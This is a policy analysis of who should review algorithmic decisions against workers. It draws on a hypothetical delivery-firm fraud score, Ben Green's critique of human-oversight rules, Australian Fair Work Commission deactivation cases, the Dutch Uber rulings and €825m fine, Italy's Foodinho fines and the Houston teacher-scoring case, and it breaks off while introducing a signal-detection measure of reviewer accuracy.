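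The study also found that workers' knowledge was important while the company was collecting data, but that nobody involved them in the analysis afterwards. They saw themselves mainly as objects of measurement, and some called themselves "lab rats". Krzywdzinski and colleagues fear that algorithmic management may concentrate knowledge among experts and make companies less interested in what workers know. If engineers at the delivery firm reviewed flags alone, they might recalculate the courier's score correctly without hearing about the porter.

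### Checking their own work

Engineers may have built or configured the system they are reviewing. Someone who wrote the rule for location mismatches might be embarrassed to find a fault in it. Managers may also press the engineer not to find one, because one confirmed fault could cast doubt on hundreds of earlier suspensions. But the person who wrote the rule knows its shortcuts and may find the fault fastest. A firm with several engineers can ask that person to explain the rule and a colleague to test it. A firm with only one engineer would need outside help, or could at least have the engineer record each test so that someone else can repeat it.

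Engineers also seldom have authority over staff. A data scientist who thinks a flag is wrong can usually only send a message to the manager who decides. The firm could give engineers the narrower power to put a flag on hold when the data behind it are unreliable, much as a laboratory technician can reject a contaminated blood sample without being qualified to diagnose the patient. An engineer could then delay the suspension until someone had spoken to the courier, and the firm would not have to put a technical department in charge of discipline.

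### When the engineers work for the vendor

All of this assumes that the employer has engineers who understand the software. When an employer has bought its system, those engineers usually work for the vendor. The delivery firm's own engineers could examine the phone records it sends to the software and the scores it gets back, but they might not know which cities the training data came from or how the software fills gaps. The vendor's engineers would know, but they have never met the couriers, and if they admitted a fault in one courier's score, their company could have to admit it to every other customer using the same product.

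Even a well-qualified reviewer may be unable to check a system whose workings are secret, as teachers in Houston discovered when they tried to verify scores that a vendor had calculated for them. Nowik argues that suppliers must give employers and workers enough information to understand how a system works, but accepts that it may often be reasonable for companies to protect trade secrets. The firm would therefore have to write the reviewer's right to see the logs into the contract before it buys the software.

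An employer can reduce its dependence on the vendor. LogisticsCorp at first relied completely on AnalyticsTech to run the software, but later licensed it and trained its own process engineers to do the analysis. The change took several years, and a company of that size can afford it more easily than a firm with 1,000 couriers.

A cheaper option is to test the software from outside. The delivery firm's engineers could resubmit the courier's record without the position data and see whether the score falls to 55. They would need permission to run the test, but not access to the vendor's code. They could also submit invented records for a house and a tower block that differ only in GPS accuracy. Such tests can show whether the software treats poor reception as suspicious, although the firm may still need the vendor to correct it.

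### The review that suits engineers

Engineers are best suited to system oversight. They can compare error rates between cities, test different thresholds and check whether a correction worked, without having to judge a person's honesty. They still need other people to find out which flags were false. The results should go to someone outside the technical team, since the engineers may be assessing their own system.

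In an appeal, an engineer should give evidence to the person who decides. The engineer could report that the phone lost its signal on all three occasions and that the score falls to 55 without the position data. The HR officer or another reviewer would combine this with the courier's explanation.

Engineers are a poor choice to decide every case at sign-off, but they can help whoever does. Once they write a test that recalculates scores without position data, they can run it on all 100 flags. Suppose 35 scores fall below 70, including those of 14 of the 20 innocent couriers. A reviewer who spends an hour on each of the 35 would need 35 hours instead of 100. But the other 65 flags would still include six innocent couriers, whose scores depend on something other than position data. If the firm suspended those 65 without a proper check, it would be making another automated decision, this time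 based on the new test.

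## The case for outside reviewers, or for banning some automated decisions

The engineer, the HR officer and the union representative could each find out part of what happened at the tower block. But the delivery firm pays or bargains with each of them, and some critics doubt that any check inside a firm protects workers well enough. These critics would either restrict what software may decide or give the review to an outsider.

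### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Ben Green of the University of Michigan doubts that people can do what oversight rules expect of them. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, a restriction he considers easy to evade because an agency can add an official who approves everything. Seven go further and require "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green finds that they treat three conditions as central.

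The reviewer must have the competence and authority to override the algorithm, but Green argues that officials in high-stakes settings usually can override it already and tend to do so badly. For example, American judges often rejected an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

The reviewer must also understand how the algorithm works. Green cites studies in which explanations did not help people use predictions better, and sometimes made them trust wrong predictions more.

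Finally, the reviewer must weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm. Green thinks this is very hard, because training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. A score also changes what people pay attention to. In simulated court decisions, people who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations. At the delivery firm, a reviewer who starts from a fraud score might spend the whole hour on whether the courier stole the food and never consider whether a warning would be enough.

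He concludes that oversight rules can do harm by making faulty systems look safe. The rules also shift blame from the leaders who chose a system to the people who operate it. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software misidentified him. The companies behind the software blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

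Green would make institutions justify a system before they use it. An agency would explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and how reliable the algorithm is. The agency would also test whether people can oversee the algorithm, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Green bases this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

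The delivery firm could run such a test cheaply by giving its HR officer 50 old cases, including ten it had already found to be false flags, and counting how many of the ten the officer clears. If the officer clears only two, the firm has little reason to expect the review to protect innocent couriers. The approval stage is harder to copy because a company has no electorate. The closest equivalent is probably an agreement with a works council, where there is one.

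### How far the argument applies to employers

Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions. A judge cannot check whether a defendant will commit a crime next year, but a reviewer can ask the porter whether the courier left three bags in the lobby. Reviewers with time to investigate may therefore do better than the judges did. Green also cites an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

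He wrote in 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal, and lawmakers have since addressed some of his objections. California has defined human involvement, and the Platform Work Directive requires regular evaluations and protects overseers from reprisal. But none of the five laws compared earlier requires employers to test, before using a system, whether their reviewers catch its errors.

His point about blame applies less directly to dismissals, because a worker who challenges one normally brings the case against the employer, no matter who signed the letter. Inside the firm, though, the blame may still fall on the district manager.

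### A ban on automated termination

Adams-Prassl would keep human reviewers and require employers to use them when dismissing people. The 2026 policy brief *Regulating AI at Work* sets out eight options for lawmakers, several of which develop the 2023 proposals. One would prohibit automated termination "in all circumstances".

A ban differs from a duty to review. Where the GDPR lets software dismiss someone, a person generally looks at the case only if the worker asks. A ban would make dismissal by software alone unlawful, even if the worker had stolen and never complained, so the employer would have to make sure that a person considers the case.

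Suppose the delivery firm's software automatically closes the accounts of every courier it flags, including 20 innocent ones each month. If ten of them appeal and a careful reviewer clears eight, 12 innocent couriers remain locked out, and the eight have lost pay while they waited. If automatic closures were banned, an equally careful reviewer would check all 20 cases before the couriers lost anything, and would clear 16. But if the firm complied by having a manager approve every flag in forty seconds, all 20 would lose their accounts, a worse result for them than the careful appeal with no ban.

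Banning automated termination largely leaves open the question of who should decide instead. Adams-Prassl's text pairs the ban with a requirement for "meaningful human involvement" but doesn't specify who should be involved, and the leaked EU draft that would ban dismissal by algorithm also leaves that choice to employers. The ban covers only termination, so software could still suspend a courier for weeks unless another law prevented it.

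Other options in the brief would put some pressure on employers to choose reviewers well. Employers would have to tell workers how far people take part in decisions, and what competence, authority and accountability those people have. They would provide this information when workers apply, when they get an offer and at least once a year afterwards. A courier could then learn that the reviewer has no power to restore accounts, and a union could raise this before anyone was suspended. But disclosure alone would not entitle the courier to a different reviewer.

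Adams-Prassl also proposes a right to accurate decisions based on valid processes. The employer would have to correct a decision if the facts or reasons behind it turned out to be wrong. A courier could use this right even if the reviewer had followed every step properly, because it covers whether the decision was right as well as how the firm reached it. If the firm still insisted that the courier stole the food, someone outside the firm would have to settle the dispute.

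The yearly impact assessments would have to evaluate whether the employer's safeguards work. A firm that relies on human review would need some evidence that its reviewers find mistakes. This requirement resembles Green's test, except that the system could already be in use. Employers would publish the assessments with confidential details removed, while worker representatives and regulators would see the full version.

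Some of the other bans in the brief need no reviewer. Adams-Prassl would forbid employers to monitor conversations with worker representatives, or to process data to predict who will exercise legal rights such as the right to organise. Nobody has to check a score for union sympathies if employers may not produce one. Such bans work for information that employers have no good reason to collect. But the delivery firm has a good reason to look for fraud, since it has 80 real cheats to find each month. Without a score, it would rely more on customers' complaints, which can also be wrong.

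### Australia's outside reviewer

Since 2025, platform workers in Australia have been able to challenge a deactivation before the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. The commission can order the company to reactivate the account and compensate the worker for lost earnings. To qualify, workers must have used the platform regularly for at least six months. According to the law firm Marsdens' *Protections for employee-like workers*, they have 21 days to apply.

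Platforms must also follow a code before they deactivate a worker. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Fair Work (Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code) Instrument 2024* (2024) contains the version that applied to the first cases. The platform generally has to warn the worker first. If the problem continues, it must send a notice with its reasons and let the worker respond. The worker may ask to discuss the notice with a company representative and may bring a supporter, such as a union official, but not a lawyer acting professionally. A "human representative" of the platform must consider the response, and the platform must make any further inquiries the response reasonably calls for.

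These requirements ensure that a worker who responds reaches a person, but the code doesn't mention that person's competence, training or authority, and it leaves the decision to "the operator". If the worker doesn't respond, nobody has to consider the case, and a complaint that would justify deactivation if true counts as a valid reason. A courier who missed the message could lose the account because of a complaint that nobody had investigated.

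Platforms may suspend the worker before they send the notice, and the code's process doesn't apply to serious misconduct, which in Australian employment law includes theft and fraud. The courier with the score of 74 might therefore get no discussion. The code is stricter about reinstatement. A reinstated worker must get back the same access to the platform and a ranking at least as high as before, which would stop a false flag from reducing the courier's later orders. The *Fair Work (Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code) Amendment Instrument 2026* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026) amended the code in June 2026.

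### The first decisions

Information Age's *Uber ordered to pay unfairly deactivated driver* describes the first case to reach a hearing. Uber deactivated Mohammad Hotak, a driver in Adelaide, after an altercation with passengers. The Transport Workers' Union, which represented Hotak, says in *Fair Work Commission orders lost pay in landmark victory* (2025) that the passengers assaulted Hotak, who had told them to stop using drugs in the car.

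Uber restored the account on 19 May 2025, almost six weeks after closing it, and then argued that the commission could no longer order a remedy. The commission disagreed and awarded lost pay, reasoning that platforms could otherwise reactivate workers during proceedings and "deny meaningful redress for unfair deactivation". Without that ruling, a platform could have closed accounts carelessly and avoided paying by reopening accounts for the few people who applied.

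A later case shows what an outsider can do with weak data. *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety* (Jacqueline So, 2026) reports that three passengers complained over four months about a driver's speeding and phone use. Uber's records put the driver at 93 km/h in a 60 km/h zone, 89 in a 40 zone and 92 in an 80 zone. The driver denied the allegations and pointed to a clean record over 6,000 trips.

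The commissioner ordered Uber to reinstate the driver. The passengers had not given evidence, Uber had told the driver too little about the complaints, and there was not enough raw driving data to support its speed figures. The delivery firm's "location mismatch: 3" might also fail for lack of raw data. An inside reviewer can ask for the raw data too, but a commissioner can rule against a company that doesn't produce it.

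This doesn't prove the driver drove safely. If Uber's figures were right, the commission returned someone to the road who had driven at more than twice the speed limit. Uber appealed, saying the commissioner had relied on the driver's credibility without hearing the evidence live.

The commission can also reinstate people because the platform handled the case badly. *Remuneration and reactivation for driver after Uber failed to handle misconduct complaints* (McNamara, 2026) describes a driver who was reinstated despite more than 15 complaints about safety and conduct, because Uber had not followed the code. The rule gives platforms a reason to investigate properly, but it puts passengers at some risk if the complaints were true.

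Platforms also win some cases. In *Application by the Applicant*, summarized on the website Fair Work Mate, the commission upheld the deactivation of an Uber Eats courier who had worked through the app since 2018. The deactivation followed three complaints about the courier's driving and a notice sent a week earlier.

### Delay, cost and distance

An independent review is of limited use if it comes after the worker has had to find another job. In October 2025, the Fair Work Commission ruled on the case of a driver whom Uber had deactivated 136 days earlier. In another case, an Uber Eats courier applied to the commission within three days of losing access but didn't get a decision until January 2026, 167 days after the deactivation. Someone who earned A$600 a week would have lost more than A$14,000 in that time. An order for lost pay can replace the money later, but it can't help the worker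 pay rent during the wait.

The best overall figures come from the independent review in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Closing Loopholes* (2026), a draft report from May. Workers made 380 applications between the start of the scheme and the end of 2025. By then the commission had dismissed 63, mostly because they fell outside its jurisdiction. By 22 April 2026 it had ordered reactivation and compensation for lost pay in eight cases. Eight out of 380 is a poor guide to workers' chances, because other cases were still open or may have ended in a settlement. According to evidence given to the review, some disputes now end after talks between platforms and unions, before anyone applies.

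A tribunal would not have the capacity to check every flag before a suspension took effect. The whole country produced about 38 applications a month, while the delivery firm's software alone flags 100 couriers. A tribunal can hear the disputes that remain after the firm's own review, so it depends on that review being good enough to keep the number small.

Commissioners also work far from the tower block, so they can learn about the locked lobby only if the courier, a representative or a witness tells them, and a courier without help may not realise that it matters. But a hearing gives the courier a chance to answer the firm's evidence, which a district manager working from a list of scores may never do.

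Some workers cannot apply at all. Fair Work Mate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026) records that the commission turned away an Amazon Flex driver who had not worked regularly for six months. Business Chamber Queensland's *The human touch* (2026) concludes from a ruling about a transcription business that a company may also fall outside the scheme if people help to allocate the work. A firm could then avoid outside review by adding a dispatcher, even one with no influence on who loses access.

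Appealing to a court is harder still. Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court dismisses Uber driver's challenge to deactivation* (30 November 2026) reported that a driver lost because the arguments, prepared with AI help, showed no jurisdictional error. A worker who only thinks the commission misjudged the facts may therefore have little chance in court.

### What platforms say about proof

In the government's review, Uber mainly objects that the commission treats deactivations like traditional dismissals. The commission expects a company to prove that misconduct happened, and it wants stronger evidence for more serious allegations. Uber says this gives too little weight to complaints from customers, who don't expect to take part in a legal case when they report a driver. Uber also criticises in-person hearings on basic questions of jurisdiction. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry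 wants the commission to settle more of those questions from written documents.

The objection is strongest in cases of alleged sexual assault. Three of the eight reactivation orders involved allegations of sexual harassment or assault that the company could not prove to the commission's standard. WESNET, a women's services network, told the review that making victims testify could traumatise them again. A passenger who expects cross-examination might also decide not to report an assault.

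Uber wants the legal test to be whether the platform had reasonable grounds to believe that the misconduct happened. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Closing Loopholes Review draft report* (2026) found merit in this and called for the standard of proof in serious misconduct cases to be clarified urgently. It gives 20 August 2026 as the date the final report reached Parliament.

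If lawmakers applied the test to every case, innocent workers would lose some of the benefit of an outside reviewer. The delivery firm could point to three complaints and three location mismatches, which might well count as reasonable grounds. The courier could then prove that the porter had the food and still lose, because the firm had reasonable grounds to believe otherwise. Lawmakers could limit the weaker test to allegations where testifying would seriously harm the person who complained. For missing meals, the firm could at least ask the customers whether they had checked with the porter.

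The union doesn't think outside review is enough either. Its national secretary, Michael Kaine, responded to the speeding case by urging Uber to invest in "proper human-led processes instead of algorithms".

### Arbitrators, regulators and inspectors

An arbitrator, a private person whose decision both sides agree to accept, could work faster than a tribunal. In the earlier example, the manager and the union representative disagreed about 31 cases a month. At an hour each, an arbitrator could decide them in about four working days, which would cost the firm €4,650 a month at €150 an hour. But if the firm alone chose and paid the arbitrator, an arbitrator who cleared too many couriers might not be hired again the next month. The firm and the union would have to appoint the arbitrator together, and a workplace without a union would need another body to do it.

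Data protection authorities can demand records and fine companies. The Dutch authority, for example, has fined Uber over its handling of drivers' data. These authorities are well suited to examining whether the delivery firm used inaccurate location data or gave its reviewers enough information. They do not usually judge whether a rule about handing over food justifies a suspension under employment law, so the courier might also need to go to a tribunal.

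Labour inspectors are better suited to overseeing systems than to hearing individual appeals. An inspector could investigate whether delivery targets push couriers to ride dangerously, for example, but could not decide whether a particular courier stole a meal. In New South Wales, a 2026 law makes clear that an employer's duty to protect health and safety covers algorithms, AI and online platforms. It also gives a new power to entry permit holders, who are typically union officials with a right to enter workplaces. According to SafeWork NSW, the state's inspectorate, most of the law will take effect only after the agency publishes guidelines on this power.

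Employers' complaint about delay is most convincing for routine decisions. If the delivery firm assigns 10,000 orders a day, an outsider cannot review each one in time, and few couriers would appeal over a single bad order. Yet a rule that repeatedly sends the same couriers up a steep hill can do more harm than one wrong suspension. An inspector could compare how the software treated different couriers over a month of assignments and order the firm to change the rule. This would not delay any deliveries and would also help couriers who had never complained.

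## What courts and regulators found when they examined real reviewers

Managers, engineers and union representatives can all claim that they would have a real influence on the courier's case, but few reviewers have had to prove it. Uber's reviewers had to do so in the Dutch courts, which considered the same team of employees in 2021 and again in 2023 and reached opposite conclusions.

Four drivers from Britain and Portugal sued Uber in Amsterdam after it accused them of fraud and closed their accounts. An Uber spokesperson told HRreview that the drivers "were only deactivated after manual reviews by our specialist team".

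### What the first court accepted

Uber explained that its software looked for signs of fraud, which a specialist team then investigated. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the team followed internal protocols and used its own knowledge and experience to confirm or rule out fraud. Two members had to agree before Uber closed an account. On 11 March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as meaningful human intervention, so the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions did not apply.

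Uber described a strong arrangement, with trained staff, written protocols and a second opinion, but the court did not test whether the team really worked this way. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that Dutch civil courts treat a statement as proven if the other side doesn't contest it, and the drivers had not contested Uber's description. The paper treats the case as clear-cut because a whole team made the decisions.

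The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange were less satisfied. Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reports their objection that drivers had to show a decision was automated before they could demand transparency about it. A driver in London who knows only that the app has stopped working would struggle to show how a decision was made in an office abroad.

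In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, Ola's software had deducted money from drivers for rides it classified as invalid. Because no person took part in the deductions, the court ordered Ola to explain the main criteria and their role in the decision. A driver who had lost part of a fare could therefore learn how the software worked, but the Uber drivers who had lost all their work on the app could not. Uber had never specified what two of the four drivers had done wrong, and WageIndicator's *March 2021* records that the court ordered it to show them the personal data behind its decision.

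In another 2021 judgment, an Amsterdam court ruled for the drivers by default because Uber had not appeared (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). This ruling is no better than the other judgment as evidence about Uber's reviewers, because the court heard nothing from Uber, while the court in the other case heard only Uber's description of them.

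### What the appeal court found missing

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked at the risk team again. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said that its software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud and that two members of the team then made the final decision. The protocols required them to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's information. One pattern the software looked for, according to Biber's *Between Humans and Machines* (2024), was a driver repeatedly cancelling rides within a short time, which may be "cancellation fraud".

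This time the court wanted evidence that the team had followed the protocols. In three of the four drivers' cases, it found too little evidence and held that the deactivations were solely automated.

The court found that Uber had not made clear "the qualifications and level of knowledge of the employees" who reviewed the decisions, according to the judgment as quoted in Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023). The court also saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that there were no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a driver after a temporary block and based its decision on that conversation.

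Uber also had not explained how the two employees had influenced the result. It could describe the steps they were supposed to take, but had no evidence that they had made any assessment of their own in these three cases. The messages to the drivers didn't show this either, because they mentioned no specific conduct. Uber's privacy statement described the deactivation of users for fraud as automated. The court concluded that the human involvement had not been "much more than a purely symbolic act".

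Biber notes that the court also considered that the team worked in Kraków. Distance alone seems weak evidence of an inadequate review, because a reviewer in Poland can telephone a driver in London, and even a manager in the next room can approve a suspension without reading the file. Distance matters more when nobody has telephoned the driver.

The fourth driver lost on this point because the court found it plausible that a human had really intervened. Uber had told the driver what the alleged fraud was, and nobody disputed that a personal interview had taken place before the deactivation. This is the best support in the case for reviewers inside the firm, because the court required only some sign that a person had engaged with the driver's case, not independence from Uber. But that standard is easy to meet, since a manager can hold an interview after making up their mind, and the court's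 reasoning, as BDK Advokati reports it, did not depend on how well the interview went.

The barristers' chambers Fountain Court and Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) both report that the court rejected Uber's reliance on humans in the loop. WageIndicator's summary describes the court's criticism of the team but ends by reporting, in what must be a mistake, that all the decisions involved meaningful human intervention.

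The court ruled on whether a process had been proved, not on whether the drivers had committed fraud. The three who won may have cheated, and the fourth may have been innocent. An employer therefore can't use the ruling to work out how often the risk team was right.

### Why two signatures prove so little

The delivery firm could copy Uber's rule and require two reviewers to agree before it closes an account. If the reviewers work separately and each has an even chance of recognising an innocent courier, both will miss the mistake a quarter of the time. Five of the 20 innocent couriers flagged each month would then lose their accounts.

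The number rises to ten if the second reviewer copies the first, and to all 20 if neither looks beyond the score. In all three scenarios the file would show two names and a unanimous decision, so a court that saw only the file could not tell which one had happened.

### A real review can cost the worker an explanation

Uber also had to give the three successful drivers information about how the software had assessed them. The company argued that this would expose trade secrets and help people evade its fraud checks. The court held that these concerns could not justify withholding all the information. Uber had to disclose the factors behind the decision and their relative weight at an aggregate level.

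The fourth driver got no such explanation. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the rulings, attributes this to the court's reading of the GDPR's right to an explanation as covering only fully automated decisions. The right did not apply once the court accepted that a person had intervened. Metikoš finds this narrow reading understandable but unfortunate, because software can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. Austria's data protection authority had taken the broader view in 2020.

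An employer has a second reason to claim that a person was involved, because the claim may also spare it from explaining the score. For platform workers, the Platform Work Directive's right to an explanation should close most of this gap in the duty to explain, wherever national law includes that right.

Even after winning, the drivers had to wait for their explanation. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not complied in the case of two drivers. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* reports that the company had provided further information only about its human review, and had argued again that the decisions weren't automated. The penalty was €4,000 a day, so the €584,000 represents 146 days of delay. The judge suggested that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model. ADCU supported the drivers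 in the case, but Eurofound records the same penalty.

### The 2026 fine: suspensions that nobody reviewed

The Dutch data protection authority found that an earlier stage of the process had no reviewer. In August 2026 it announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for deactivations between 2018 and 2022. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, calls this the second-largest penalty under European privacy law.

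In 2020 the human rights association Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch regulator took over the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, and found that Uber's software automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud. The software also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and permanently closed their accounts if the ratings stayed low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

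Uber disputes part of this. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review, according to Reuters text in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. The two sides disagree about whether anyone reviewed a low-rated driver's case before Uber permanently closed the account.

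The argument over temporary suspensions is more about whether a short one matters. If the delivery firm suspends its 20 innocent couriers automatically and a good reviewer restores them all after three days, couriers who earn €100 a day lose a total of €6,000 every month. The regulator treated lost income as serious enough to require human review before a suspension. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). An employer with an excellent appeal reviewer could still break the law by suspending workers automatically before that reviewer sees the case.

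EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EU's board of data protection authorities, reports that Uber has stopped the violations and has appealed, and that there was no final court decision as of 8 October 2026. The courts could still reduce or overturn the fine. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, notes that three earlier Dutch fines against Uber are also unresolved. Even if this fine stands, it will have come six years after the drivers complained, and the money will go to the state.

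In a newer case, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation argues that Uber breaks the same GDPR rule when software sets drivers' pay for each ride and chooses who gets it. Uber could hardly hire people to check every one of these decisions, so if the court agrees with the foundation, the company would probably have to change the system or persuade the court that an exception applies.

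### Foodinho: a score with nobody to complain to

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has twice fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo. It imposed the first fine, of €2.6 million, in June 2021. Foodinho gave each rider an "excellence" score, based partly on ratings from customers and restaurants and on work during busy hours. Riders with higher scores could book their working hours earlier, so a rider with a low score might find the good hours already taken.

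The Garante found that Foodinho had not made sure its systems' results were accurate and had no adequate procedure for riders to reach a person, give their view and contest a decision. The Garante ordered Foodinho to create these safeguards and to guard against discrimination through customer ratings. For example, a restaurant that is always slow might blame riders for late food, and nobody would be responsible for checking whether the riders were at fault.

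The second case began after Sebastian Galassi, a 26-year-old rider, died in a collision with a car while making a delivery in Florence in October 2022. The next day, the company sent his account a message saying it had been deactivated for breaching the terms and conditions. The Garante opened an investigation and in November 2024 fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders.

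It found that Foodinho blocked or deactivated accounts with a standard message that did not tell riders how to contest the decision or get the account back. It also criticised the automated systems that scored riders and assigned orders. Someone who tried to call Galassi about the missing delivery might have learned what had happened, and would at least have had a reason to wait.

In 2021 the Garante ordered Foodinho to give riders access to a person, but three years later it was still finding serious faults in how the company treated them. When a regulator orders an employer to provide a reviewer, someone has to check afterward that workers can reach one.

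### Houston: officials who could not check the score

In Houston, Texas, the people with authority over the decision were easy to identify. They could not verify the number in front of them.

The city's school district used EVAAS, software from SAS, to rate teachers. It predicted pupils' test results from their earlier ones and attributed the difference between predicted and actual results to the teacher. The district could use a low score as grounds for ending a teacher's contract. SAS treated its equations and source code as trade secrets, and the district did not check the scores independently. The teachers' expert concluded that teachers could not reproduce their scores from the information they received.

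The teachers' union sued, and in May 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, ruled on the district's request to end the case without a trial. He sided with the district on several claims but allowed the teachers to go to trial on their claim that the district had denied them due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment by the state. Teachers had no way to verify their scores, so they could not show that a score was wrong.

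According to the judgment, the district told teachers that it could not correct an error in one score without rerunning the analysis for everyone, which would be expensive and might change other teachers' results. Smith called this the system's "house-of-cards fragility".

As a simplified example, suppose three teachers' pupils improve by 10, 12 and 14 points, and the software scores each teacher against the average of 12. The scores are −2, 0 and +2. If the 10 was a typing error for 13, correcting it raises the average to 13 and changes the scores to 0, −1 and +1, so the other two teachers each lose a point.

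The delivery firm avoids this problem because its threshold is fixed at 70, so it can recalculate one courier's score without affecting the others. If it flagged the 100 highest scores each month, clearing one courier by correcting their data would put the next courier on the list. A reviewer might then hesitate to correct mistakes.

The teachers also alleged that the district pressed for classroom observation ratings to match the software's scores. They lost the legal claim they based on this, but such pressure would still be a risk. A head teacher who has watched 20 lessons has independent evidence about a teacher, and that evidence is worth much less if it is adjusted to fit the score.

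The district settled later in 2017, before trial, and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as the teachers could not verify them. The ruling has limited reach because it only let a claim proceed, and because it rested on constitutional due process, which binds public employers but not a private delivery firm.

### Who looked, and what they could do

| Case | Reviewer | Could see | Could change | Evidence missing |
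|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, three drivers accused of fraud | Two employees in Kraków | The software's signal and, under the protocols, other facts | Could rule out fraud, since both had to agree to deactivate | Qualifications, contact with the driver, effect on the decision |
| Uber, the fourth driver | Uber staff, after an interview | The driver's own account as well | The same, on Uber's description | Enough for the court |
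| Uber, automatic suspensions and low ratings | Nobody, according to the regulator | Nothing | Nothing | Any human decision (Uber disputes this for permanent deactivations) |
| Foodinho | Nobody whom riders had an adequate way to reach | Not established | Not established | A procedure for contesting decisions, and checks on accuracy |
| Houston schools | School and district officials | Scores and classroom observations, but not the vendor's code | Employment decisions, but not one score by itself | Any independent check of the scores |

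The Uber and Houston cases began with complaints or lawsuits that a union or campaign group supported, and the Garante opened its second Foodinho investigation after a rider's death. Reviewers in cases that come to light in these ways are probably worse than those at the average firm. The cases also can't show which kind of reviewer is best, because none of the reviewers was a union representative or an outsider, and the courts did not compare Uber's team with anyone else.

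### Questions a court is likely to ask

If the courier with the score of 74 sued the delivery firm, a court would probably first ask whether a person decided before the courier lost access, or whether the software suspended the account and left the check for later. The 2026 fine suggests that even a short automatic suspension can itself be a decision.

A court would then want to know who the reviewer was and what that person knew. The appeal court did not accept "specialist team" as a sufficient answer. The firm's HR officer could cite training in reading position data, and a district manager could cite years of work in the same streets, either of which would be a better answer than a job title.

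If the reviewer had only the score and the words "location mismatch: 3", the firm would have authority over the courier but no way to check the number, much like the officials in Houston.

The court would ask whether the courier had a chance to answer before the decision became final. The fourth Uber driver's case differed from the other three on this point. A chance to answer would have let the courier explain about the locked lobby and the porter. The courier would also need to know what the accusation was, because nobody can answer a message that mentions only "unusual activity".

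A review can also be judged by whether the reviewer could have reached a different result, and whether the firm's reviewers ever do. If they spoke to 900 flagged couriers in a year and one flag in five was false, about 180 of those couriers would have been innocent. If the reviewers cleared 150, the firm could produce the kind of examples and figures that the appeal court looked for and did not find. If they cleared none, the conversations probably made no difference.

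A court might also ask whether the firm corrected the data behind a mistake as well as restoring the account.

The firm would need to support these answers with records made at the time of the decision. The Uber drivers' appeal ended about three years after their dispute with the company began, and a reviewer who handles 1,200 flags a year is unlikely to remember one courier after that long.

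## Whether reviewers catch wrong decisions: the experiments

The Amsterdam courts could ask what Uber's reviewers had done but could not find out how often the reviewers were right. Researchers can measure this in an experiment if they know in advance which recommendations are wrong.

### Measuring a reviewer

The hit rate is the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer overrides, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right decisions they override. Suppose a reviewer at the delivery firm overrides half of the month's 20 false flags and a tenth of the 80 correct ones. Ten innocent couriers keep their accounts, ten lose them, and eight couriers who cheated go back to work.

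Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Half of the area under the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. A tenth of it lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below the middle, so z(0.1) is −1.28. This reviewer's d′ is therefore 0 − (−1.28), or 1.28.

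The formula assumes that every flag leaves the reviewer with some doubt, and that the doubt is stronger on average when the courier is innocent. The distance between the average doubt about innocent couriers and about guilty ones is d′. The reviewer overrides a flag when the doubt passes a personal cut-off. Someone with a lower cut-off overrides more often without being any better at telling innocent couriers from guilty ones. This approach is called signal detection theory, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

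| Reviewer of 100 flags | Innocent couriers cleared (of 20) | Cheats cleared (of 80) | Correct decisions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every flag | 0 | 0 | 80 | Cannot be calculated |
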